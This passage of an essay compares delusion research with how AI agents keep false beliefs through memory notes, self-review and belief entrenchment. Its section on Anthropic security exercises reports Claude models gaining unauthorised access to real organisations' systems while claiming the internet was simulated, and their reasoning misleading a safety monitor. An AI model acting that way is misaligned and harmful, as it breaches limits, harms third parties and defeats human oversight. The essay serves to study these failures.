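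The agent failed the other 14 tasks, including the one with the mug, even without its notes. Dixit and colleagues conclude that these tasks were beyond its abilities. So there is no evidence that the notes about the tomato caused the failure in the mug task.

That conclusion doesn't fit the paper's other results. The paper lists between 2 and 14 trials to solution for the original runs, but elsewhere reports that none of the 16 tasks were solved. If the list is right, the agent solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks within ten trials with its notes and none without them. Either the notes sometimes helped or the new runs differed from the old ones in some other way. The two cases in which memory did harm don't depend on this discrepancy, but they are a small sample.

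### A repair that fixed the notes

To improve the notes, Dixit and colleagues used a small program to look for signs of what had gone wrong in each failed trial, instead of asking the agent to work it out. The program searched the trial's record for commands that got the reply "Nothing happens" or that the agent had repeated. It then added these commands and the task description to the prompt for the next reflection.

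The right object now appeared in 134 of 156 reflections (86%), and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. The extra success came in a task where the agent had kept following a search plan from a different room layout. The rise in correct mentions was partly to be expected, since the new prompt included the task and an instruction to name the exact objects.

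On the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories, the agent solved two before the repair and two after, though not the same two. It solved the new one on its first attempt, before it had written any reflections, so the repair can't explain that success.

With GPT-4o-mini and the original Reflexion method, all 142 reflections named the right object. The newer model still solved only the two tasks that GPT-3.5-turbo had solved without memory, and its reflections remained repetitive (RRR 0.53). It also made new mistakes. In one task, it entered numbered plans from its notes as commands and got "Nothing happens" for nine trials in a row. Forgetting the task may therefore be a weakness of one old model, while repeating an unhelpful note is more general. Both models are much less capable than current agents.

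### Kept: errors that survive rewriting

Reflexion adds new notes and leaves the old ones as they were. Other agents keep a single summary and rewrite it at every step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, write the update as

$$p_t = f_\theta(g,\; p_{t-1},\; a_{t-1},\; o_t)$$

where the model $f_\theta$ produces the new summary $p_t$ from the current subtask $g$, the previous summary $p_{t-1}$, the last action $a_{t-1}$ and the new observation $o_t$. If the old summary and the observation disagree, the model has to choose between them.

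In one run, the agent recorded in its summary that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the room but kept recording the substance through several more observations of an empty pot, until the claim became vague and then disappeared without a correction. The agent also repeated its mistake about the room after correcting it.

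Choi and colleagues call the persistence of an existing error "self-consistency bias". The pot is a better example of it than the mug because the agent had the evidence when it wrote and used only half of it. But Choi and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, so it shows only that such errors can happen, not how often.

They also compared four kinds of extra training. One penalises the model if a small change to the old summary causes a larger change in its internal representation of the new one. The ratio of the two changes is

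$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert q_t - \tilde{q}_t \rVert}{\lVert \phi(p_{t-1}) - \phi(\tilde{p}_{t-1}) \rVert + \delta}$$

where $\tilde{p}_{t-1}$ is the altered old summary, $q_t$ and $\tilde{q}_t$ represent the new summaries that follow from the original and altered versions, $\phi$ turns text into numbers, and $\delta$ prevents division by zero. If the ratio were 0.8 at every step, the influence of an error would shrink to about 11% after ten updates. So would the influence of a true fact that the agent could no longer observe.

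This training raised the number of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks that a small Llama model completed from 124 to 127 out of 134. Training the model to predict a reward-related label raised it to 128. The other two methods lowered it, and combining all four did worse than using either successful method alone. These scores measure the whole agent's performance, and Choi and colleagues didn't test whether any of the methods made false claims less persistent.

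Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, provide evidence from a stronger model. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 of a set of visual puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the same puzzles, with the correct solutions in front of it, and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds it could solve only about half. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

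| What the model could do | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Edit its old notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records instead of notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues identify editing as the most harmful step, but the table suggests that seeing the old notes did more harm. Banning edits gained about 7 points, and hiding the old notes gained another 20.

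An early mistake may therefore do much of its damage by influencing later notes, though these scores don't show which false claims remained in memory.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* warns that agents can reproduce their earlier errors, and deleting a false note may not prevent this. An agent that erased its notes about the tomato but kept the transcripts of its search for one could draw the same conclusion again. The evidence that errors reproduce this way is only a correlation between earlier and later faulty rules. In a more direct comparison, agents wrote guidance for each task and then either stored it or threw it away. Throwing it away raised success in all four settings, with the largest gain from 26.7% to 54.7% and the smallest from 92.7% to 96.0%.

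### Retrieved: relevance is not accuracy

There is less evidence about retrieval than about the other three steps. Many systems select notes by relevance to the current task, but this offers little protection because a false note about the right task is still highly relevant. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave two Qwen3.5 models memories from earlier attempts at 684 web-browsing tasks. Without a relevance filter, the memories lowered one model's success rate by 1.9 percentage points and raised the other's by 1.7. With a filter, both models did worse than with no memory, by 2.3 and 1.7 points.

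### Obeyed: memory against the page

Chen and colleagues then tested how agents respond to a wrong memory in their context. They wrote plausible but mistaken advice for 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The advice referred to real buttons and links, so an agent could follow it without an error. Each model attempted each task with and without the advice, and another model judged whether its first action followed the advice. The table shows the results when the advice was visible at every step. The success rates cover only the tasks in which the model followed the advice.

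| Model | Followed the wrong advice | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The models followed the advice about equally often, but performance fell most in the two that did best without it, and only their declines were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues call this the compliance trap. More capable models were no more likely to reject bad advice, and their performance had more room to fall.

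The 77 tasks were chosen because memory affected the outcome in earlier runs, so they probably exaggerate the effect. MemTrapBench was therefore built with 231 longer tasks that weren't selected this way. Wrong advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points across four models. Correct advice raised it by 25 to 31 points, and advice about a different task made little difference, so the harm came from the content of the wrong advice, not from the extra text.

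In one group of these tasks, the agent's error comes close to the clinical definition of a delusion. The website displayed an explicit correction, but the agent's memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini-3-Flash solved about a quarter of these tasks without the memory and none with it. But the agents may have been following an instruction more than holding a belief. Reflexion's notes about the tomato contained no such instruction.

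The advice had almost the same effect whether it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or below the text of each web page. After wrong advice had changed their course, both Qwen models returned to the path they would have taken without it in only 7 to 15% of cases.

The researchers planted all of this advice, so the results show how agents treat false memories but not how often agents write them. An agent might trust its own notes more or less than planted ones. All the tasks also took place in a web browser, where a wrong click can be hard to undo.

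A warning to verify the memory before acting reduced the harm to Qwen3.5-27B by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit of correct advice by 11.0 points. The model became less likely to use any memory, true or false. Another approach was to let the agent try each task without memory and provide the advice only if it failed. On MemTrapBench, this worked as well as always providing correct advice (53.7% against 53.2%). However, Chen and colleagues tested it only with correct advice, and an agent that has just failed might follow false advice just as readily.

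## Discounting and avoiding contrary evidence

A false belief shouldn't last long if the person or agent keeps encountering evidence against it and gives that evidence its proper weight. The widow has had a clean blood test, and her daughter drinks from the same pot. Her belief in the poisoning can survive only if she gives this evidence too little weight or stops encountering it.

Psychologists have four terms for what might go wrong. The widow jumps to conclusions if she decides that her tea is poisoned after one or two bitter cups. She shows confirmation bias if she then looks mainly for evidence of poisoning, for example by searching her neighbour's bin for packaging without checking whether her tea is stale. She shows a bias against disconfirmatory evidence if she hears about the clean blood test and barely changes her mind. She shows avoidance if she stops drinking tea at home and so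 never finds out that it is harmless. Clinicians also call precautions such as pouring the tea away safety behaviours.

### Deciding too soon

Researchers usually measure jumping to conclusions with the beads task. One jar contains 85 black beads and 15 red ones, and another has the colors reversed. The experimenter picks a jar out of sight and shows beads from it one at a time until the participant is certain which jar it is. People who decide after two beads or fewer count as jumping to conclusions, according to *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*.

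A meta-analysis cited in *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* found that people with psychosis asked for fewer beads than healthy people. Among those with psychosis, people with delusions asked for fewer than people without them.

Deciding early can be reasonable. Each black bead multiplies the odds of the mostly black jar by 85/15, so one bead makes that jar 85% likely and two make it 97% likely. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* notes that healthy people usually ask for more beads anyway. With a harder 60:40 mix, two black beads make the mostly black jar only 69% likely.

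*Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) used both versions. Its 28 patients with delusions decided sooner than healthy people on both. But 35 healthy people prone to delusional ideas were no hastier than 32 who weren't, and they were less hasty on the easier version. The habit therefore doesn't increase steadily with delusional thinking.

The beads task also ends when the participant decides, so it can't show what happens to the belief afterwards. Someone who adopts a belief after two beads might drop it just as quickly. Lincoln and colleagues are not convinced that jumping to conclusions explains why delusions last, and note that some theories add separate biases to explain this.

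### Hearing the evidence and keeping the belief

In the usual test for a bias against disconfirmatory evidence, participants get a story in three steps. In an example from *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, they first learn that Jenny can't fall asleep. They rate several explanations, including that she is nervous about an exam and that she is excited about Christmas. They later learn that she can't wait for morning, which makes the exam explanation unlikely. Someone with the bias still rates it as plausible.

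The name of the bias may be too narrow. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a study that included 43 patients with delusions. The severely delusional patients rated disproved explanations too high and the correct explanation too low. They seemed to make less use of new information in general, whether it counted for or against an idea.

Someone can miss contrary evidence by discounting it or by not looking at it. In *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024) separated the two by showing people blurred pictures of social situations that gradually became clearer, and letting them skip the later pictures. People with more psychosis-like traits were worse at revising their interpretations but still looked for information. The participants weren't patients, so people with established delusions might behave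 differently.

The best pooled results concern belief inflexibility, a broader term for difficulty revising beliefs. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of meta-analyses, reports a medium-sized relationship between inflexibility and the overall severity of delusions in people with psychotic disorders. The relationship is medium to large for how convinced patients are of their delusions, and small for preoccupation and distress. Delusions are defined partly by resistance to evidence, so some relationship between inflexibility and conviction is expected whatever the cause.

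Lincoln and colleagues find little convincing evidence that the proposed biases maintain delusions. They doubt even the evidence that delusions correlate with the bias against disconfirmatory evidence. To show that a bias maintains delusions, researchers would also have to reduce the bias and find that the delusions weaken markedly. Lincoln and colleagues know of no study that has done this for any of the proposed biases.

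### Never testing the belief

Suppose the widow pours away every cup of tea and stays healthy. She may conclude that her caution saved her life. But she would have stayed healthy whether or not the tea was poisoned:

$$\frac{P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{poisoned, poured away})}{P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{not poisoned, poured away})} = 1$$

Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by this ratio, so her good health shouldn't change her belief. If she credits the precaution for her health, she counts an uninformative result as support for her belief.

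It may still be sensible for someone who thinks there is a small chance of poison to pour the tea away. She would lose only a cup of tea, whereas drinking it could kill her. One theory in Lincoln and colleagues' review explains some delusions through this sort of calculation.

The evidence for avoidance is somewhat better than for the reasoning biases. In surveys of healthy people, avoidance and other defensive behaviours were among the strongest predictors of how severe their paranoia was. Fear of others could also cause avoidance, but therapies that reduce avoidance provide some indirect evidence that avoidance helps maintain the fear. But avoidance is a poor explanation for grandiose beliefs that involve no fear, or for delusions in patients who still see plenty of people and so continue to meet evidence against their beliefs.

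An agent can avoid contrary evidence without fearing it. In a hypothetical example, an agent tries to load customer records in bulk while the database happens to be restarting. The import fails, and the agent writes, "Bulk import always fails. Add records one at a time." In later sessions it reads the note and uses the slow method, which works. Each success seems to confirm the advice, although bulk import would have worked too.

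An agent's mistaken note that a method always fails lasts longer than a mistaken note that a method always works. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods once each, and each works 90% of the time. On average, two will fail by chance. If the agent writes notes to avoid those two and obeys them, it never discovers the mistake. If it wrongly writes that an unreliable method always works, it will use the method again and soon see it fail. Retrying each failed method once before writing the note would reduce the expected number of false warnings from 2 to 0.2, provided the failures are independent.

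The agent in this example could perfectly weigh all the evidence it sees and still keep the false belief, because the note determines which evidence it sees.

### Updates that can be predicted in advance

Confirmation bias is hard to measure in a single case, because a person or model that becomes more confident may have had a good reason. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) instead look across many questions for belief entrenchment, which they define as a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence.

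Their measure relies on a property of Bayesian reasoning called the martingale property. If $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability someone gives to a claim and $\Delta b$ is the later change, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

for every starting probability $p$. A rational reasoner can expect to change their mind but can't expect to change it in a particular direction. If they knew that they would be more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today.

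For example, an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a disk is faulty. It is about to run a test that detects 90% of faulty disks but also flags 15% of good ones. The test has a 60% chance of flagging the disk, which would raise the agent's estimate to 90%, and a 40% chance of not flagging it, which would lower the estimate to 15%. The weighted average of these two estimates is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6, the same as the agent's estimate before the test.

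He and colleagues test for departures from this with a regression:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change that the starting belief doesn't predict. The Martingale Score $M$ is the estimated slope. If $p_i$ is the starting belief on question $i$, $d_i$ is the change that follows, and a bar marks an average over all the questions, then

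$$M = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(d_i - \bar d)}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

Suppose a model's starting belief is 0.2 on one question and 0.8 on another, and after reasoning it moves to 0.1 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1 and +0.1, so the change rises by 0.2 as the starting belief rises by 0.6, which gives a slope of 1/3. If the model had moved to 0.3 and 0.7, the slope would be −1/3, meaning that it tends to become less confident in its first answers.

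A score of zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning. A model that never revised its beliefs would get a perfect score, because its $\Delta b$ would be 0 on every question. The measure can only detect beliefs that are still becoming more extreme, so it would miss one that was already completely fixed, such as a long-standing delusion.

### What the models did

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models predicted real events, judged opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers gave the models no special instructions in some runs, told them to consider that they might be wrong in others, and told them to argue only for their existing beliefs in the rest.

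With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These are small, but they apply to each step of reasoning, so if a score of 0.037 held for ten steps, the gap between a high and a low starting belief would grow by about 44%.

The instruction to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no instructions. Telling the models to argue for their existing belief raised the average only to 0.082, although an analysis that controlled for the other factors found a much larger effect. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from paper decisions under this instruction.

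Debate reduced entrenchment on average. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero, but several debates about papers had scores above 0.17. Only DeepSeek R1 was clearly less entrenched than the other models. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning, like the Qwen3 thinking models that ignored planted errors in the running-total experiment. One model is too few to show that this training caused the difference, and all six models are now old.

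He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting, combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, the trend in Brier scores went from slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero to above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate this link for paper decisions, and suggest that acceptance is too noisy a standard. Across the experiments, reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

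### Bias, or a cautious first answer?

A positive slope could also come from first answers that are too cautious. If a model starts near 50% by default and then reasons further, its estimates will predictably move away from 50%. The harm, if any, depends on how often the model is right. The table shows the expected Brier score for events to which a model first assigns a probability of 80%.

| How often the events happen | Brier score if the model stays at 80% | Brier score if it moves to 90% |
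|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both rows have the same slope, but in the second the extra confidence is an improvement. The model still departs from ideal Bayesian reasoning there because its first answer didn't use all the information it had, which is a different fault from entrenchment. In forecasting, the link with accuracy suggests that the movement was often harmful. There is no such check for the opinions, which had the highest average score with step-by-step reasoning.

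The experiment also didn't test how models respond to outside evidence that arrives later. After the question, the models mostly read only their own reasoning or that of a copy. The result is therefore closer to the descending loop in circular inference than to the widow's response to her blood test. The descending loop pushes a belief further in the direction it already leans.

Another weakness is the use of a model as judge. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step. Its ratings correlated with other models' at 0.75 to 0.78 and with two people's at 0.88 and 0.72, though the two people rated only 20 and 18 problems. He et al. conclude that judge bias is very unlikely to explain their results.

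Random mistakes by the judge would not push the slope up. If the judge rates the starting belief too high, the change that follows looks too low, which pushes the slope down. But a consistent error could push it up, and judges who share that error can still agree with each other. The judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to give its own estimate as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how well the reasoning persuaded it. A one-sided argument could persuade GPT-4o even if the first model's confidence never changed.

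### Models that were told they were in a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models encountered strong evidence against something in their instructions. The models had to find a secret stored on a target computer. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Four models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

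Two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, repeatedly wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated. Anthropic showed the outputs these models had seen, one at a time, to separate copies of the same models.

| Model | Judged real when shown alone | Described as real during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% |

The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, while Mythos 5 often didn't comment on whether an output was real. Unlike the copies, Mythos 5 had also read the instructions, which gave it a good reason to expect a simulation. But that reason should have carried less weight as contrary evidence accumulated. If an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, seven independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should bring its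 confidence below 50%.

The models explained away contrary evidence by supposing that the simulation was more elaborate. After finding many real web addresses, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". The research model concluded that someone had copied the entire internet. A perfect copy would look exactly like the real internet, so nothing the model found there could count against the idea. Lincoln and colleagues mention a similar theory about people, in which the brain adds a new belief to explain contrary evidence and keeps the original one. The widow did this when she decided that the blood test could not detect her neighbour's poison. But each addition makes the whole story less likely, because it now also requires an undetectable poison or a copy of the internet.

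The research model spent about 50,000 tokens of reasoning systematically testing whether its surroundings were real, which Mythos 5 never did, but it misread the evidence it found and still reached the wrong answer. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the wrong answer 75% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it said every time that it had none.

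The need to finish the task may have helped sustain the research model's belief. When Anthropic added an option to give up without penalty, the model always took it soon after its original target shut down. Once it began to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up only 40% of the time. Similarly, according to motivational theories of delusion, people keep a belief partly because it meets a need.

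### Did they believe it?

In July 2026, Anthropic published a first account of three of the incidents, in which it attributed them to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong because the explanation had relied on the models' stated beliefs.

One reason for doubt is that Mythos 5's actions did not match its statements. In replays, researchers edited its context just before it committed to a harmful plan, adding clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When a line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, it abandoned its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

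Researchers also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By its 250th action, only about 15% did. The share fell to nearly zero after the software replaced the older context with a summary, then rose to about 40% after another summary. Describing the question as a private note raised the share from 13% to 27%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

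Another explanation is that Mythos 5 was continuing what it had already been doing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder. This explanation resembles self-conditioning and doesn't require the model to believe anything about the internet.

The idea of a simulation came from Mythos 5's instructions, whatever the model believed, so the incidents are evidence about how a false belief persists, not how an agent forms one. Anthropic suggests that training may have made the models readier to accept the idea, since many training tasks are simulations. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still showed some biased reasoning in later tests, but much less of it.

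Anthropic later tested an automated monitor on the record of these actions, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor too. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

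## Why an agent often misses its own errors

Claude Mythos 5 rarely described the internet as real during its security exercise, although copies of it usually recognised the same outputs as real. An agent may therefore miss a false claim during its own work even if it is able to recognise it. One of the main theories of delusion also separates what causes an odd idea from the failure to reject it.

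### An odd idea that nobody rejects

Sweat measurements provide the best evidence about where the impostor idea in the Capgras delusion comes from. A familiar face normally makes people sweat slightly more than a stranger's face does, and electrodes on the skin can detect the difference. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay describe a study of five Capgras patients whose skin responded no more to famous faces than to unfamiliar ones. The patients still recognised every famous face, and their skin responses weren't weak in general. A later study found the same result with the faces of patients' own relatives.

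A man with this impairment sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife, but his body doesn't respond as it should. Coltheart and colleagues argue that "this isn't my wife" is a legitimate guess at the reason. They rely on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abduction, in which there is some reason to suspect a claim is true if it would explain a surprising fact. Here the surprising fact is the missing response, and the claim is that the woman is a stranger. The claim doesn't have to be plausible at this stage, as long as it predicts the missing response. This leaves Parrott's question open, because a fault in the man's own brain would predict the missing response equally well.

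Plausibility matters when the man decides whether to believe the idea. The idea is absurd, his wife protests, and his friends and doctors tell him he is wrong. According to two-factor theory, he believes it anyway because a second impairment affects how he evaluates beliefs.

### The first impairment without the delusion

The argument for a second impairment depends on people who have only the first. Daniel Tranel and colleagues studied four patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their skin responses also did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces, but none of them believed that familiar people were impostors.

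Coltheart and colleagues look for the same pattern in other delusions. One patient, TH, treated mirrors as windows. When an examiner held an object over his shoulder, he reached into the mirror for it. He also believed his reflection was a stranger. Other patients have the same trouble with mirrors but recognize their own reflections.

Corlett and colleagues had called the argument for two factors compelling, but three years later Corlett (2019) found two problems in an earlier paper on the four frontal patients. The patients' skin responded to almost no emotionally significant pictures, so their impairment may not be the one that produces the Capgras delusion. In two of them, the damage also reached the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where two-factor theorists had tentatively located belief evaluation. If damage there prevents people from rejecting odd ideas, these two should have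 been deluded.

McKay (2019) replies in *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications* that two-factor theorists had discussed the first problem in 2000 and had turned to other cases they found more convincing. He answers the second by arguing that the area is large enough for damage to miss the relevant circuits. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because damage to the area without a delusion no longer counts against it.

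One-factor theorists can accept the brain scans. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, deny that their theory ever treated a strange experience as sufficient for a delusion. Other things can contribute, as long as they fall within the normal range. For example, two people with normal reasoning might hear the same noise at night, and only one might conclude that there is a burglar. On this view, something else distinguishes the frontal patients from people with the Capgras delusion, but it need not be an impairment. Nie (2025), in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*, argues that the evidence favours two factors.

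Two-factor theorists also have to explain why someone who can't evaluate beliefs properly has only one strange belief. Coltheart and colleagues answer that the ability is weakened rather than lost. Some people whose left side is paralysed after a stroke insist that their left arm belongs to someone else. Cold water in the left ear, which activates the right side of the brain, can make them accept the arm as their own for a few hours. A weakened ability might be enough to reject an odd idea that occurs once, but the impostor idea keeps coming back, as a false note does when an agent loads it every session.

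### The same error in two places

A language model might miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to catch it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these causes by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, the error might be that 1 + 1 is 3. In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui's software writes the wrong answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. A model that corrects the error in the first condition but not in the second must have known enough to correct it.

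The size of this gap is the "self-correction blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

Each $P$ is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% of those in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that hadn't been trained to reason at length was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

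Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer.

| Questions | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

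"Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to solve most of these problems. But the result doesn't show that they left the wrong answer uncorrected because it was their own. A model has to start a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in the model's own turn, "The answer is 3" already looks complete, and the most likely next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the writer's role from the effect of the error's position in the conversation. The score also counts correct final answers, so a model that ignored the user's mistake and solved the problem from scratch would be scored as having corrected it.

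The test also planted only wrong answers, so a word that made a model doubt everything would produce good results. An agent that reviews its own work also needs to leave correct answers alone.

### A lack of practice at changing course

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples chat models learn from. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words that often signal a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In the datasets for ordinary chat models, the typical example had none. In two datasets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

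To test the explanation, Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. This reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples weren't about maths, so the model probably hadn't just become better at maths. On the school maths problems, it recovered from 36% of the errors in its own turn, up from 2%. But it recovered from fewer errors in the user's turn (56%, down from 65%), so part of the reduction in the blind spot on these problems didn't come from better self-correction.

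Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised that to 79.3%, and turning thinking on raised it to 89.4%. Qwen3 models were also unaffected by planted errors in the running-total experiment when they could think first.

### Errors that the model made itself

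A planted error is often one the model would never make. To study natural errors, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then used the user's turn to show each model its own mistakes. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases.

Tsui treats this as the minimum share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. Some of these successes could be luck, since a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes works. The remaining 89 to 96% are ambiguous, because a model may have noticed that something was wrong without finding the right answer, or it may have repeated the mistake.

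A model that doesn't know a rule of geometry will make errors as a result, and it will miss them for the same reason. It can therefore repeat a mistake without having a separate fault in how it checks its work. The 64.5% figure provides little evidence about such errors, because Tsui designed that experiment to exclude them.

### Grading its own code

An agent may be able to catch a mistake by recognising that a piece of work is bad, even if it hasn't found the right answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix real software bugs and then rate how likely each fix was to be correct. The researchers ran each project's tests to find out which fixes worked.

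AUROC, the measure used for the ratings, is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.99 when the model saw its fix in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The model therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken code.

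The 0.99 is surprisingly high for a rater that only reads the code, so the drop is more informative than the starting level. It is also unclear which model the scores describe, because the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater but a figure caption says GPT-5 rated its own code.

When the fix came from a different model, the score stayed at 0.99 wherever the fix appeared in the conversation. This seems to conflict with the large effect of planted errors in Tsui's experiment. The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. That request may make a model reconsider someone else's text, as "Wait" does, but have less effect on code that the model has just judged good enough to write.

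In related tests on insecure code, explicitly telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. Letting it reason more did not consistently improve them either. Reasoning may therefore help more with a sum the model can redo than with a judgement it has already made.

### Moving the review to a new session

If the earlier conversation distorts an agent's review of its work, the finished work can be copied into a new session and reviewed there. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five deliberate errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

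In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Review | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
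| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). So an agent that reviews its work twice should probably do the second review in a new session, but the experiment doesn't show that a new session is better for the first review. Even in a new session, the model found an average of only 1.4 of the five errors in each piece.

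Song originally reported clear advantages over all three alternatives, but after rechecking the records excluded one run of same-session reviews that couldn't be confirmed as unedited model output. With that run included, all three differences would still have been significant. Language could also have favoured either side, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, while the scoring software compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors.

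The fresh context made a much clearer difference in the coding experiment. Song used deliberate errors, while Khullar and colleagues studied fixes that the model had written as real attempts. If a model is lenient mainly towards work it had judged to be good, a test with deliberate errors would miss much of the benefit of a new session.

### What a new session leaves in place

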